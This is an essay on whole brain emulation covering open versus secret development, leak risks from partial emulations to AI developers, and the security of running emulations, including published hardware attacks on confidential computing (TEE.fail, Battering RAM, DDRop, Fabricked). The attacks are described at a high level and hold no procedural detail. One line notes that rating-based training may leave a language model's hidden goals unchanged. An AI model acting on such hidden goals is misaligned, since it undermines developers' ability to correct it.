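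Openness might not keep small groups from developing the technology. In a model that Bostrom calls too simple to be realistic, developers need a certain number of key ideas, and each researcher finds them at a fixed rate. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available. A team of ten then has a 65% chance, which is about 6.5 times as high. If everyone works in secret and needs five ideas, the team is about 11,700 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all, because its advantage multiplies with each idea. If four of the five are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. So if the scans and most of the software were public, and computers were already good enough, the last idea could come from almost anyone, including someone with no interest in safety, though that person would still need a great many chips.

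Bostrom judges that, on balance, a closer race seems to increase existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future. A closer race would make monopoly less likely but global coordination harder. The argument is weaker for emulation, because the race would probably have fewer entrants and human motives are a better starting point than unknown ones. It is strongest where the software and a usable human scan are both public.

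In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum also separates near-term benefits from later dangers. He worries that emulations might displace biological humans and then turn out not to be conscious, in which case the world would lose the best thing about humanity. Since nobody can yet weigh such risks, he thinks there is a case for delaying the neuroscience and imaging research that emulation needs. But the same research helps medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection, so its benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term. He says some lines of research may eventually need restriction but doesn't name any. The obvious candidates are those with few uses apart from running a person, such as software that turns a complete human scan into a working model.

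A restriction of this kind can be public. A government could openly forbid a line of research, or a profession could openly agree to pause it, and outsiders would then know what to look for.

### Five groups and one secret

Secrecy becomes harder to maintain as more groups share the secret, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, though Sandberg and Eckersley recommended open development. The paper considers several agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for all of them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else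 thought the item was worth less.

If each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five groups and a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If each group has a 10% chance every year, the probability over five years is about 93%.

Much depends on who decides whether to publish. The table assumes that each of the five groups has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, and that this chance is the same whether publication would do harm or good.

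| Rule for publishing | Chance of publication if it would do harm | Chance of publication if it would do good |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish alone | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| One group, chosen in advance, decides for all | 10% | 90% |
| A majority of the five decides | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Majority voting does well in both cases, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend it where the groups can communicate and will accept the result. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group can then block something useful.

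Real decisions are rarely independent. If the groups always decided alike, because they shared the same advisers or obeyed the same government, the chance of release would be 10% however many groups there were. If each group considered publishing only when the other four had refused, the chance could be as high as 50%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a crisis affecting all five groups, and that each is 50% likely to publish in a crisis and about 5.6% likely otherwise. Each group's overall chance of publishing is still 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes falls from 41% to about 32%. If the crisis comes, that chance rises to 97%. A secret could therefore look safe for years and then come out during a war or a political emergency, which may be the worst time.

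Bostrom and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. He assumed that other scientists were making similar discoveries, and he was right. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb works, without anyone breaking a confidence, and published it. Until then, only four governments are thought to have known.

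The formula covers only deliberate publication, but staff also change jobs and take what they know with them. This is one reason *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls it implausible that a project could prevent leaks all the way to emulation.

Groups can lower the risk by agreeing on a procedure beforehand. American microbiologists did so in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines. But the microbiologists could all meet and talk, and their pause was short, whereas emulation projects in rival countries might have to keep an agreement for decades.

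### Who could object to what a secret project does

The same reasoning would discourage whistleblowers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed releasing them, so a vote among those officials would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest widening the imagined vote to include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, but suggest that the successes may just be more memorable than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online post, takes up this concession.

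An emulation project would need a vote that includes people outside its staff. The staff might all agree that their tests are harmless, but the tests would most affect the running copies and the person whose brain was scanned. In Salamon's plan, the safety work consists of testing a person, restarting them and testing them again. She compared the result to the Panopticon, a prison designed to keep inmates under constant observation, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. Outsiders could not raise those objections if the project were secret.

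Secrecy can also keep developers from noticing their own mistakes. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about performance, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders may therefore improve safety more than performance. In an emulation project, staff will notice if a copy can't do its job, but they have a strong incentive to believe it when it says it feels fine.

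Rivals would have to guess what a secret project had achieved, and they might assume the worst. Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he thought the Germans were probably building one. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the Americans would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project. An emulation project that hides its progress could provoke an attack, or a race with competitors who are further behind than it fears. But disclosure doesn't always calm a race. In a simple model that Bostrom cites, developers take more risks when they know how capable their competitors are.

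### Between open and secret

Bostrom favours openness about safety methods, goals and governance even where a project keeps its code secret. For an emulation project, that could mean a public register of running copies, a right of inspection, and published rules on consent and deletion. These measures would answer much of the objection about hidden abuse without giving anyone the software.

Shulman proposes a way for two rival powers to inspect each other. Each adds its own trusted emulations to a joint team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects the team from tampering. The members can send only short, public messages, and they are regularly reset to an earlier saved state so that they cannot bring secrets back to their own side. Even in this arrangement, the protective program has to be public, because neither side would trust code that only the other had seen.

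Bostrom suggests that a project might begin open and close later, since findings published long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. This would suit today's work on flies and worms. But the project would have to recognise when to close, which would be hard if the breakthrough came suddenly. A project that may close later also can't credibly promise to share the benefits, and the hope of sharing them is one of the main reasons for openness.

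Staged release starts closed and widens access as evidence of safety builds up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends something similar for AI models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers would decide how openly to release each model by assessing its risks and showing that it is safe, though there is no commonly adopted standard yet for when to release an advanced model openly. An emulation project might admit independent inspectors first, then approved hospitals and universities, and the public last. Before each step, it could require that hired intruders had tried for several years to steal a test file and failed. Only the last step would be wholly irreversible, but each earlier one would give more people access to the software. If fifty institutions hold the code and each has an independent 1% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 39%, nearly the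 same as for five institutions at 10% each.

Licensed access reduces that problem if customers can use the software without receiving a copy. The customer sends an emulation file to the project, which checks that the person emulated has consented, runs the file on its own machines and records every copy. The project can also cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But it then holds every customer's files, so a single theft could expose them all, and its owners would have power over every emulation in the world. A few independent licensors would spread this power, but the code could then leak from more places.

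The remaining compromise is to publish the methods and software but keep personal files closed. This would keep most of the benefits of openness, but everyone's safety would depend on protecting the files and the machines that run them. Bostrom observes that many different datasets can often serve a research purpose equally well. Laboratories could therefore publish pieces of many people's brains but never most of any one brain. This would greatly hinder research on how distant regions of one brain connect, though it would have little effect on research into how synapses work.

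## The case that dangerous knowledge leaks before an emulation exists

The forum essay that doubts a secret project could prevent leaks also argues that emulation research is harmful by default, whether open or closed. It argues that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of a brain long before they can reproduce a person, and that AI developers could use those parts as soon as they exist. Its author does not object to the goal itself, because a finished emulation would start with human values and might improve its own thinking enough to stop anyone from building an AI that kills everyone.

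The essay defines a partial emulation as anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't speak or think. An accurate long-term model of one neuron would count. The author worries as much about the tools and knowledge for making partial emulations as about the emulations themselves.

### How the parts come first

The argument starts from the claim that progress will be piecemeal. The author expects results to be noisy, partial and expensive at first and to improve slowly. The author thinks this is much likelier than a project spending 95% of its time building a scanner and then getting all its brain data at once.

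They will also improve unevenly. Some brain tissue is fairly uniform, so a good model of one patch may work for many others, while other structures are rare, deep or unlike anything around them. Electrical signals last milliseconds, but changes in gene activity can alter a neuron over hours. So at any time, researchers will be able to model some features and not others. More money would help with the hard features, but the author expects many of them to take a long time to model.

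The features that make a brain capable may well be among the easier ones to emulate. Nobody has shown this, but it seems unlikely that a team must reproduce competence and decency together or not at all. AI developers would then adopt whatever worked, since they already have the staff and machines to try it. According to the essay, the company Flourish has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm, and another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. This is good evidence that partial emulations would find users, but not that anyone can yet make a useful one.

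A team in a hurry might also fill gaps in its emulation with machine learning. Suppose it can model how neurons fire but not how synapses change over a day. It could replace the missing process with a trainable component and adjust that component until the whole system performed well. But it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to be a particular person. As the artificial component did more of the learning, the system might become less like the person. The team would also have shown AI developers how to combine modeled parts of a brain with trained software.

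Some of the fly demonstrations that Mineault examined are a small example of this, but they count partly against the argument, because the trained component produced nearly all of the result and the developer gained almost nothing from the brain. The essay also concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, which it attributes to neuroscience not having got very far. That explanation may be right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because it predicts little transfer until the field is close to success.

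### Negative until the end

The author concludes that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. The percentages are only illustrative. On this view, the research becomes net harmful once it makes serious progress and remains so until a faithful human emulation runs.

Suppose a project that gets seriously under way has a probability q of finishing. Finishing would lower the risk of human extinction by B, and leaks along the way would raise it by H. The project is worth starting only if qB > H. For example, if one such project in twenty finishes, and success would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, the leaks must add less than one point.

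The sum also suggests that a project could be worth finishing even if it should never have started. By the time it has solved 90% of the problems, most of the leaks have happened and nobody can undo them. The decision then depends on whether the much better chance of success outweighs the extra harm of going on. The author accepts a similar argument. If Flourish or another group had already worked out the dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI, a race to complete a human emulation might make sense, because it would leak little more.

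The calculation leaves out any benefits that arrive before an emulation exists, such as medical uses and anything people learn from partial knowledge of the brain about making AI safe. If those benefits are large, the research could have positive value well before it is complete.

### Why one closed project might not be enough

The author finds it somewhat implausible that leaks could be prevented by doing all the work in one well-funded, well-guarded project that publishes nothing until it has an emulation. A human emulation would be by far the most complex thing people have ever made, and the project would last many years. Departing staff would take knowledge with them, and rivals would gain even from learning that something could be done, since they would then know where to look. Isolation would also slow the project down. The author says that an AI safety research group that shares nothing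 has to solve the whole problem alone, and that the problem is too hard for that.

The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and, at the project's peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers. If 2,000 people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% a year. However, most of them would be handling tissue and would know little that an AI developer wanted. The much smaller group working on how neurons compute and learn would hold the valuable secrets. That group would be easier to watch, but a single member could remember what it knew and pass it on.

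A project might instead try to avoid making anything dangerous by copying a brain without understanding it. It could, for example, record and simulate every atom, and disband without publishing if that failed. The author grants that this is coherent but doesn't believe it would work, because every proposal for making emulation affordable involves simplifying and testing small pieces, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a lump of cortex.

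Another proposal is to leave learning out. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of one plan for emulation, sets out the standard reason for thinking that most of a neuron's chemistry can be ignored:

1. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond more quickly still.
2. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse.
3. Everything else must therefore be electrical, and electrical differences in tissue exist only across membranes.
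4. So the processing that matters happens in membranes and synapses.

This argument is good for the next second of thought, but it doesn't cover learning, which is slow. According to the essay, an emulation without the slow processes might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, and would be about as useful as a present-day language model. It would also be of little use for Shulman's scheme of starting a fresh copy for each short job. One way the essay could be wrong, by its own account, is if an electrical emulation turned out to be both easy and useful. A project could then have many of the benefits without revealing how brains learn.

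Starting with small animals also seems safer, and one commenter on the essay claimed that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence. The author replied that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, greatly enlarge it and train it. No one knows whether that would produce anything intelligent. Success is most plausible if the cortex uses much the same learning process everywhere, so that a larger cortex would be more capable.

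The author would also reconsider if partial emulations proved harder for AI developers to use than the essay assumes, or if some kinds of research, especially mapping the brain's connections, proved helpful on balance. The author acknowledges not being an expert in neuroscience and not having searched hard for a plan that avoids the problem.

### Wiring and learning

The exception for mapping comes from Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and its links with neuroscience, divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, which he thinks are the main source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, including the social instincts from which he thinks morality grows. He wants researchers to understand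 the drives first and the learning algorithms much later. Otherwise people might have algorithms capable of AGI without knowing how to make them compassionate.

Connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, would help with the drives much more than with the learning. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits with different jobs. Most have received little study, so cheap maps would save much work. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. Byrnes compares it to the trained parameters of an AI model, which give only indirect information about the procedure that trained them.

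Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, turn a similar idea into a policy proposal. They say the brain maps made so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociability. Developers of language models rely on people's ratings of the models' answers, which shape outward behaviour but may leave hidden goals unchanged. Knowing how the brain's reward circuits work could help developers design better reward functions, the formulas that tell an AI system in training how well it is doing, though this is more a hope than a result. A map would not show which circuits produce compassion, and according to the forum memo, such findings probably would not add much to what people can learn more cheaply by studying living humans and language models.

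Byrnes answers only part of the essay because he accepts its main premise. He thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build a brain-like AI, and that somebody would probably do so first. He hopes that complete human connectomes will be in storage before anyone understands the brain's learning algorithms, so that an emulation could follow soon after that discovery. His plan also needs secrecy, but only about the algorithms and only at the end, when very good secrecy and some luck might give an emulation a few years without competition.

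The timing looks doubtful. In 2023 Byrnes thought it "not crazy" to hope for human connectomes in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that it was somewhat optimistic to expect even a mouse connectome within about ten years. Three years later, the largest mouse map still covers only a tiny part of the brain. If researchers understand the cortex before they have mapped the deep structures, Byrnes expects any emulation built at that point to have the wrong drives, which would remove most of the reason to build one.

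His comparison with AI models also matters because people with the right software can run a trained model without knowing how its makers trained it. A published connectome is of little use to an AI developer today because nobody has software that can run it and let it go on learning. If someone later published that software, every connectome already in public would become usable at once. The safety of releasing maps of the mammalian cortex now therefore depends on how well other people keep that software secret later.

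### Protection by obscurity

In the discussion under the essay, its author says that most neuroscience is fine and objects only to work that noticeably erodes the obscurity now protecting the brain's algorithms. A defender of connectomics replied that much of this protection has already gone, because tens of thousands of papers describe the mouse cortex and atlases record gene activity in every type of cell in it. The defender added that a laboratory with a modest grant would probably have measured anything about a small piece of cortex long before a whole-brain project did.

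Both can be right. The algorithms are protected because nobody has managed to put the published facts together, not because anyone is keeping a secret. One laboratory's silence won't preserve that protection if another solves the problem, and well-funded groups are now trying.

The two disagree about how long people could make it last. The essay's author thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay work on the algorithms considerably, though not forever. The defender points out that such research is legal everywhere, needs only small models and ordinary computers, and often comes from people who believe they are making AI safer. Norms seem likely to work better on large institutes that need public money than on a few theorists with a new idea. A delay of some years would still be useful if somebody took advantage of it.

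### If advanced AI comes first

Leaked knowledge about the brain might matter much less if advanced AI arrives by another route. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. The forum memo suggests that even this estimate refers to a generic brain that cannot learn. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

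Even with AGI to help, emulation would take 7 to 20 months by the memo's estimates, if nothing goes badly wrong. Working out how neurons compute and change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. Testing on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and the human scan 2 to 4 more.

An appendix estimates how much $100 million spent on emulation research before AGI would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days, with low and high cases of 0.2 and 4 days. The memo estimates that the same money would bring emulation forward by about nine days once AGI had arrived.

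These figures deserve limited trust. According to the memo, its appendices are mostly the work of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The appendix containing these figures also gives the annual spending as $2 billion to $4 billion in one place and $1 billion to $2 billion in another, though the larger figure would only make the effect smaller.

A bigger difficulty is that the estimate averages over all the ways in which $100 million might be spent, most of which would fail, while the essay is about a project that makes real progress. An average of 0.8 days is compatible with a 1 in 2,300 chance of a discovery that brings AGI five years closer, and no effect otherwise. So the estimate suggests that a typical grant does little harm, but we can infer little from it about a project that is succeeding.

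The late arrival of emulation also weakens the case for the research. Knowledge could leak during the work and before AGI, even if the finished emulation comes after AGI, and the world would then suffer the harm without the hoped-for rescue. One commenter on the essay argued that leaks hardly matter because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The author replied that an emulation could rescue anyone only if it had abilities that AI systems still lacked, and that a project close to building one would already have put some of those abilities into a computer.

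According to the memo, emulation would be useful during the arrival of AGI mainly if governments have agreed to halt AI development and the halt lasts long enough. The memo's estimate is about a 1% chance that emulations are useful and such a halt is feasible. Leaks would be most dangerous in that world, because a new algorithm from neuroscience could let someone break the halt with modest equipment. Without a halt, both the leaks and the emulation would matter less.

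People who want emulation for other reasons, such as medicine or survival after death, are better placed because they could leave the most sensitive work until advanced AI exists. By then, partial emulations would add little to what AI developers can already do. Waiting would also set these people back little if the memo is right that AGI would do most of the work anyway.

### Separate decisions for data and algorithms

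If the leak argument is even partly right, a project should decide separately whether to publish its maps and whether to publish what it discovers about how brains learn. This complicates the compromise of publishing general knowledge and keeping personal files private. According to the forum memo, most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, while the rules by which synapses change would be largely the same for everyone. Publishing the rules would therefore threaten nobody's privacy, and a research agency would normally want to do so, but the rules are also what an AI developer would most like to have.

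The table applies both concerns to five kinds of result. The judgments are inferences from the arguments above, and the third column assumes Byrnes is right about what wiring reveals.

| Result | Risk to the person scanned | Use to AI developers | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly and worm connectomes | None | Little | Publish |
| Maps of the human hypothalamus and brainstem | Some, if one donor supplies most of the data | Little for making AI more capable, perhaps more for making it safe | Publish, using many donors |
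| Complete mammalian connectomes | None for a mouse, very high for a human | Little until the learning rules are known | Review before release for mice, keep private for humans |
| Rules for how synapses change | None | Potentially large | Restrict |
| Software that combines brain models with trained components | Depends on the data | Potentially large | Restrict |

The boundary would be hard to draw in places. The system Kording and colleagues propose would infer the current settings of synapses, which is closer to a map than to a learning rule. But a laboratory with the tissue and equipment for that work would be well placed to study how the settings change.

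Enforcement would also be easiest for the work that matters least. A regulator could easily find a project with 16,000 microscopes, but probably not a theorist working on a new learning rule. The experiments needed to discover the learning rules would be harder to hide than theory and easier to hide than the microscopes. The memo estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many would be enough. If a million were enough, an AI company could pay for the whole programme itself and publish nothing, and a regulation that bound only publicly funded laboratories would not apply to it.

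## Whether an emulation can be kept secure on the computer that runs it

Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness depends on secure computers, and in 2015 Eckersley doubted the security of those then on sale. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he thought engineers would have to rebuild hardware security from scratch. Processors leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions because their designers traded some security for speed. A computer also contains many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody had rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. Eckersley expected AI developers to neglect this work because they compete to be first, and the builders of emulations could have the same incentive.

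### What a thief could do with a copy

A project would have to protect the stored emulation file, every backup, the running copy, and the running copy's inputs and outputs. Whoever controls the inputs could deceive the emulation without altering its emulated brain, for example by faking a message from its family. The outputs would include the emulation's private conversations.

Most stolen data loses value once the owner reacts. For example, a bank can cancel a card, and a company can change its passwords. The owner of a stolen emulation file can do nothing similar, because the file holds a person's memories and character, and the thief can run it as long as they have a suitable computer.

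A thief could try to extract the emulated person's secrets by running a copy, questioning it, and restoring the saved state whenever an attempt failed. The copy would not remember earlier attempts, so the thief could try thousands of lies and threats until one worked. Some of the secrets would belong to other people, such as the person's employer or family. The thief could also hurt the copy indefinitely.

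The owner might never find out that an emulation was stolen, because copying a file leaves the original where it was. The risk of theft also builds up over time. If each site that stores the file has an independent 0.5% chance per year of a thief copying it, the chance of at least one theft within 50 years is 22% with a single site and 71% with five. But having fewer backups makes it more likely that a fire or a failed disk destroys the last one.

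How well a defence works depends on the attacker. Outside intruders have to find a way in, while staff already have access. The host can do almost anything to the machines. A supplier may have put a weakness into a chip before the host bought it.

### Encrypting the stored file

Encryption protects a stored file well. A modern cipher such as AES-256 has 2^256 possible keys, far too many to guess, so a thief who takes only the encrypted file gets nothing useful unless someone breaks the cipher later. That possibility matters more for an emulation than for a bank card number, because the emulation may still be worth stealing in 50 years.

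The owner must then protect the key. A thief who gets it can read the file, and if the owner loses it, no one can recover the person. Secret sharing, a standard method, divides the key among several keepers. For example, it can be set up so that any three of five keepers can rebuild the key, but any two learn nothing about it. If each keeper independently has a 10% chance of betraying the owner and a 10% chance of losing their piece, the chance that at least three betray the owner is about 0.9%, as is the chance that too few pieces remain to rebuild the key. With a single keeper, each risk would be 10%.

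Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a newsletter whose author admits to little expertise, relays a reader's suggestion for preventing copying. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip a response that nobody can reproduce in another chip, and an owner could lock a file to that response. The file would then work only on that chip. If the chip failed, the file would be useless, so the owner would want an unlocked backup, which a thief could target instead.

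None of this protects a running copy. An ordinary processor must decrypt the data to work on it, and the host controls the processor.

### Software with a proof

Most break-ins exploit mistakes in software, and for small programs, mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of mistake. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what each program can access). In 2009 its developers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that it prevents one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. In a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, professional hackers started inside one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer and failed to reach the flight controls.

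A kernel like this could isolate a running copy from the network and from other customers' programs. The simulation software would not need its own proof for this, because the kernel would confine it regardless of any bugs it contained.

However, the proof holds only if the hardware behaves as its manual describes, and it doesn't rule out leaks through timing. It also doesn't prevent a host from installing a different kernel, or an employee from using permissions that the specification grants.

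The other difficulty is the amount of code to be proved. The 2009 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the work on tools and methods. At the same rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. An emulation spread over 20,000 chips would depend on much code outside the kernel, including drivers, network software and chip firmware, much of which manufacturers keep secret. A project could prove the most important parts correct and isolate the rest, but it would have to design the system that way from the start.

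### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the main commercial answer to the problem of the host. It uses features of the processor to keep data secret from the operator of the machine while the processor works on it. For an emulation, it would go roughly like this:

1. The processor sets up a sealed area and encrypts that area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip.
2. It records which software is in the area and signs a statement to that effect. This is called attestation.
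3. The emulation's owner checks the signature and sends the key to the emulation file only if the machine is genuine and the software is right.
4. The emulation runs, and an operator who looks at the memory sees only encrypted data.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chip maker AMD's version, lists whom a customer must still trust: AMD, whoever wrote the program inside the sealed area, and whoever physically hosts the machine, who must not attack the hardware. The customer need not trust the people who run the host's software. In most cloud data centres, the same company hosts the machines and runs that software, so the customer has to trust the company not to tamper with its own machines while distrusting its system administrators.

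In autumn 2025 researchers showed that that second kind of trust might be largely misplaced. In each of three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, someone with physical access attached a small device to a server's memory. The device for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university where some of the attack's developers work. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* puts the device for TEE.fail at under $1,000. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers.

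The most serious result was the theft of attestation keys. A host with such a key can forge the signed statement in step 2 and make an unprotected machine appear protected. An emulation's owner would check the statement, find nothing wrong and send the host the decryption key for the file. TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips most likely to run an emulation.

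The chip makers replied that these attacks were outside what they had promised to prevent. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, and Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Replying to the other two attacks, Intel said that an optional mode on its newer chips gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to find out who physically controls the machines they rely on.

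Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. The makers had stated in their technical documents that the enclaves did not protect against it, so they broke no written promise. But Schneier's objection matters more for emulation, because an emulation's owner wants protection from the host above all.

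A full repair will take new hardware. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM is that identical data at the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result, and only a change to the processor's encryption engine can fix that. The paper also says, reasonably, that well-guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. Guards help against intruders, but because they work for the host, they offer an emulation little protection from the host itself.

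The attacks have continued in 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a device costing under $200 that makes a server lose updates to its memory, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. On one of Intel's systems, the attackers gained full control of protected programs. Simple software patches can't fix this either, and Intel and AMD again say it is outside their threat models. If the server were running an emulation, a lost update might prevent the emulation from forming a new memory.

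Some attacks need no physical access. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack that let a malicious host read and alter protected memory on AMD servers. Tom's Hardware reported that it worked every time. AMD responded with firmware updates. AMD told SecurityWeek that server patches for StackWarp, another flaw in its confidential computing, had been available since July 2025, before the researchers published.

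Attestation has another weakness, even when the keys are safe. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a customer check a genuine server and then divert the data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the signed statement to the connection, and none prevented this.

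For now, confidential computing would make it harder for a remote intruder, or an employee without access to the running hardware, to copy an emulation, but it would give the emulation's owner little protection from a determined operator of the host computer. A redesigned processor might protect it better, though the owner would still have to trust the manufacturer.

### Computing on encrypted data

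Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data it cannot read, so the data's owner does not have to trust the hardware to keep it secret. For example, the owner encrypts the numbers 2 and 3 and sends them to the host computer. The host adds them without learning what they are and returns an encrypted result, which the owner decrypts to get 5. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any sequence of additions and multiplications, so in principle a host could run a whole emulation without being able to read its thoughts.

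The obstacle is cost. If encryption made computation 1,000 times slower, an emulation that would otherwise cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour would cost $20 million to $80 million. Nobody has measured the slowdown for an emulation, but researchers have for neural networks. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran three neural networks on Nvidia chips with and without encryption. The largest was Llama3-8B, a fairly small language model, which processed a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then ran a similar task with the same model about four times as fast.

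The table gives times on one H100 and applies each slowdown to the estimated running cost. The last row compares the encrypted time from You and colleagues with the unencrypted time from Jayashankar and colleagues, because You and colleagues did not report an unencrypted time.

| Encrypted task | Time without encryption | Time with encryption | Slowdown | One hour of an emulation at that slowdown |
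|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, a small image classifier | 0.003 s | 0.62 s | About 200 times | $4 million to $17 million |
| BERT-Base, an older language model | 0.007 s | 36.1 s | About 5,200 times | $103 million to $413 million |
| Llama3-8B, Jayashankar and colleagues | 0.03 s | 370 s | About 12,300 times | $247 million to $987 million |
| Llama3-8B, You and colleagues | 0.03 s | 94.5 s | About 3,150 times | $63 million to $252 million |

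Even if encryption multiplied the computing required by only 3,150, one emulation running in real time would need the equivalent of 32 million to 126 million H100s, compared with a forecast world total of 40 million at the end of 2026. On the chips that an unencrypted emulation needs, running one day of the emulated person's life would take about eight and a half years.

An emulation would probably do worse under encryption than a language model. The usual encryption scheme for neural networks can only add, multiply and shift numbers around, so programmers have to approximate everything else with polynomials. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and polynomials approximate that sharp step badly. The program also has to refresh the encrypted data after a certain number of multiplications, which is slow. The Llama3-8B run needed 5,890 refreshes.

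The host also can't skip work when the decision to skip it depends on encrypted data. An unencrypted emulation can ignore a synapse until a signal arrives, as the running-cost estimate assumes. The host of an encrypted emulation can't see which neurons have fired, so it has to update every synapse at every step. If neurons fire once a second and the program takes 10,000 steps a second, the encrypted emulation needs about 10,000 times as many synapse updates as the unencrypted one.

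Homomorphic encryption also multiplies the memory needed, which *Rosemary* (2026) puts at 1,000 to 100,000 times as much. An emulation's synapses would take up 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes unencrypted, and so 3 to 5 million terabytes encrypted, even at the lowest figure. Jayashankar and colleagues shrank the encoded weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Llama3-8B from 112 terabytes to just under one by exploiting repetition in the weights, which the server could read. An emulation's synapse strengths are much of what its owner wants to hide, so they would have to be encrypted, and properly encrypted data has no repetition to exploit.

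The slowdown is shrinking quickly, however. Feldmann and Samardzic (2022) put it at 10,000 to 100,000 times in carefully optimised software. In March 2026 Intel demonstrated a dedicated chip, Heracles, which The Stack reports is about 5,000 times as fast at computing on encrypted data as Intel's best ordinary processors. The gain over the figures in the table would be smaller, because graphics processors are already much faster than ordinary ones. Using eight graphics processors, Jayashankar and colleagues came within a factor of 4.4 of the best simulated design for a dedicated chip. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and nothing else improves, offsetting a 3,150-fold slowdown would take about 23 years. An owner could therefore afford an ordinary emulation more than two decades before an encrypted one, and most owners would probably not wait.

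Jayashankar and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption keeps data confidential but does not, by itself, show that the host did the computation correctly. A host could run an encrypted emulation many times without being able to read any of the copies or their answers. It could also return to an old saved state, stop the program, or combine numbers of its own choosing with the encrypted ones. That last step would tamper with a person, though the host could not see the effect or choose a particular harm.

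### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

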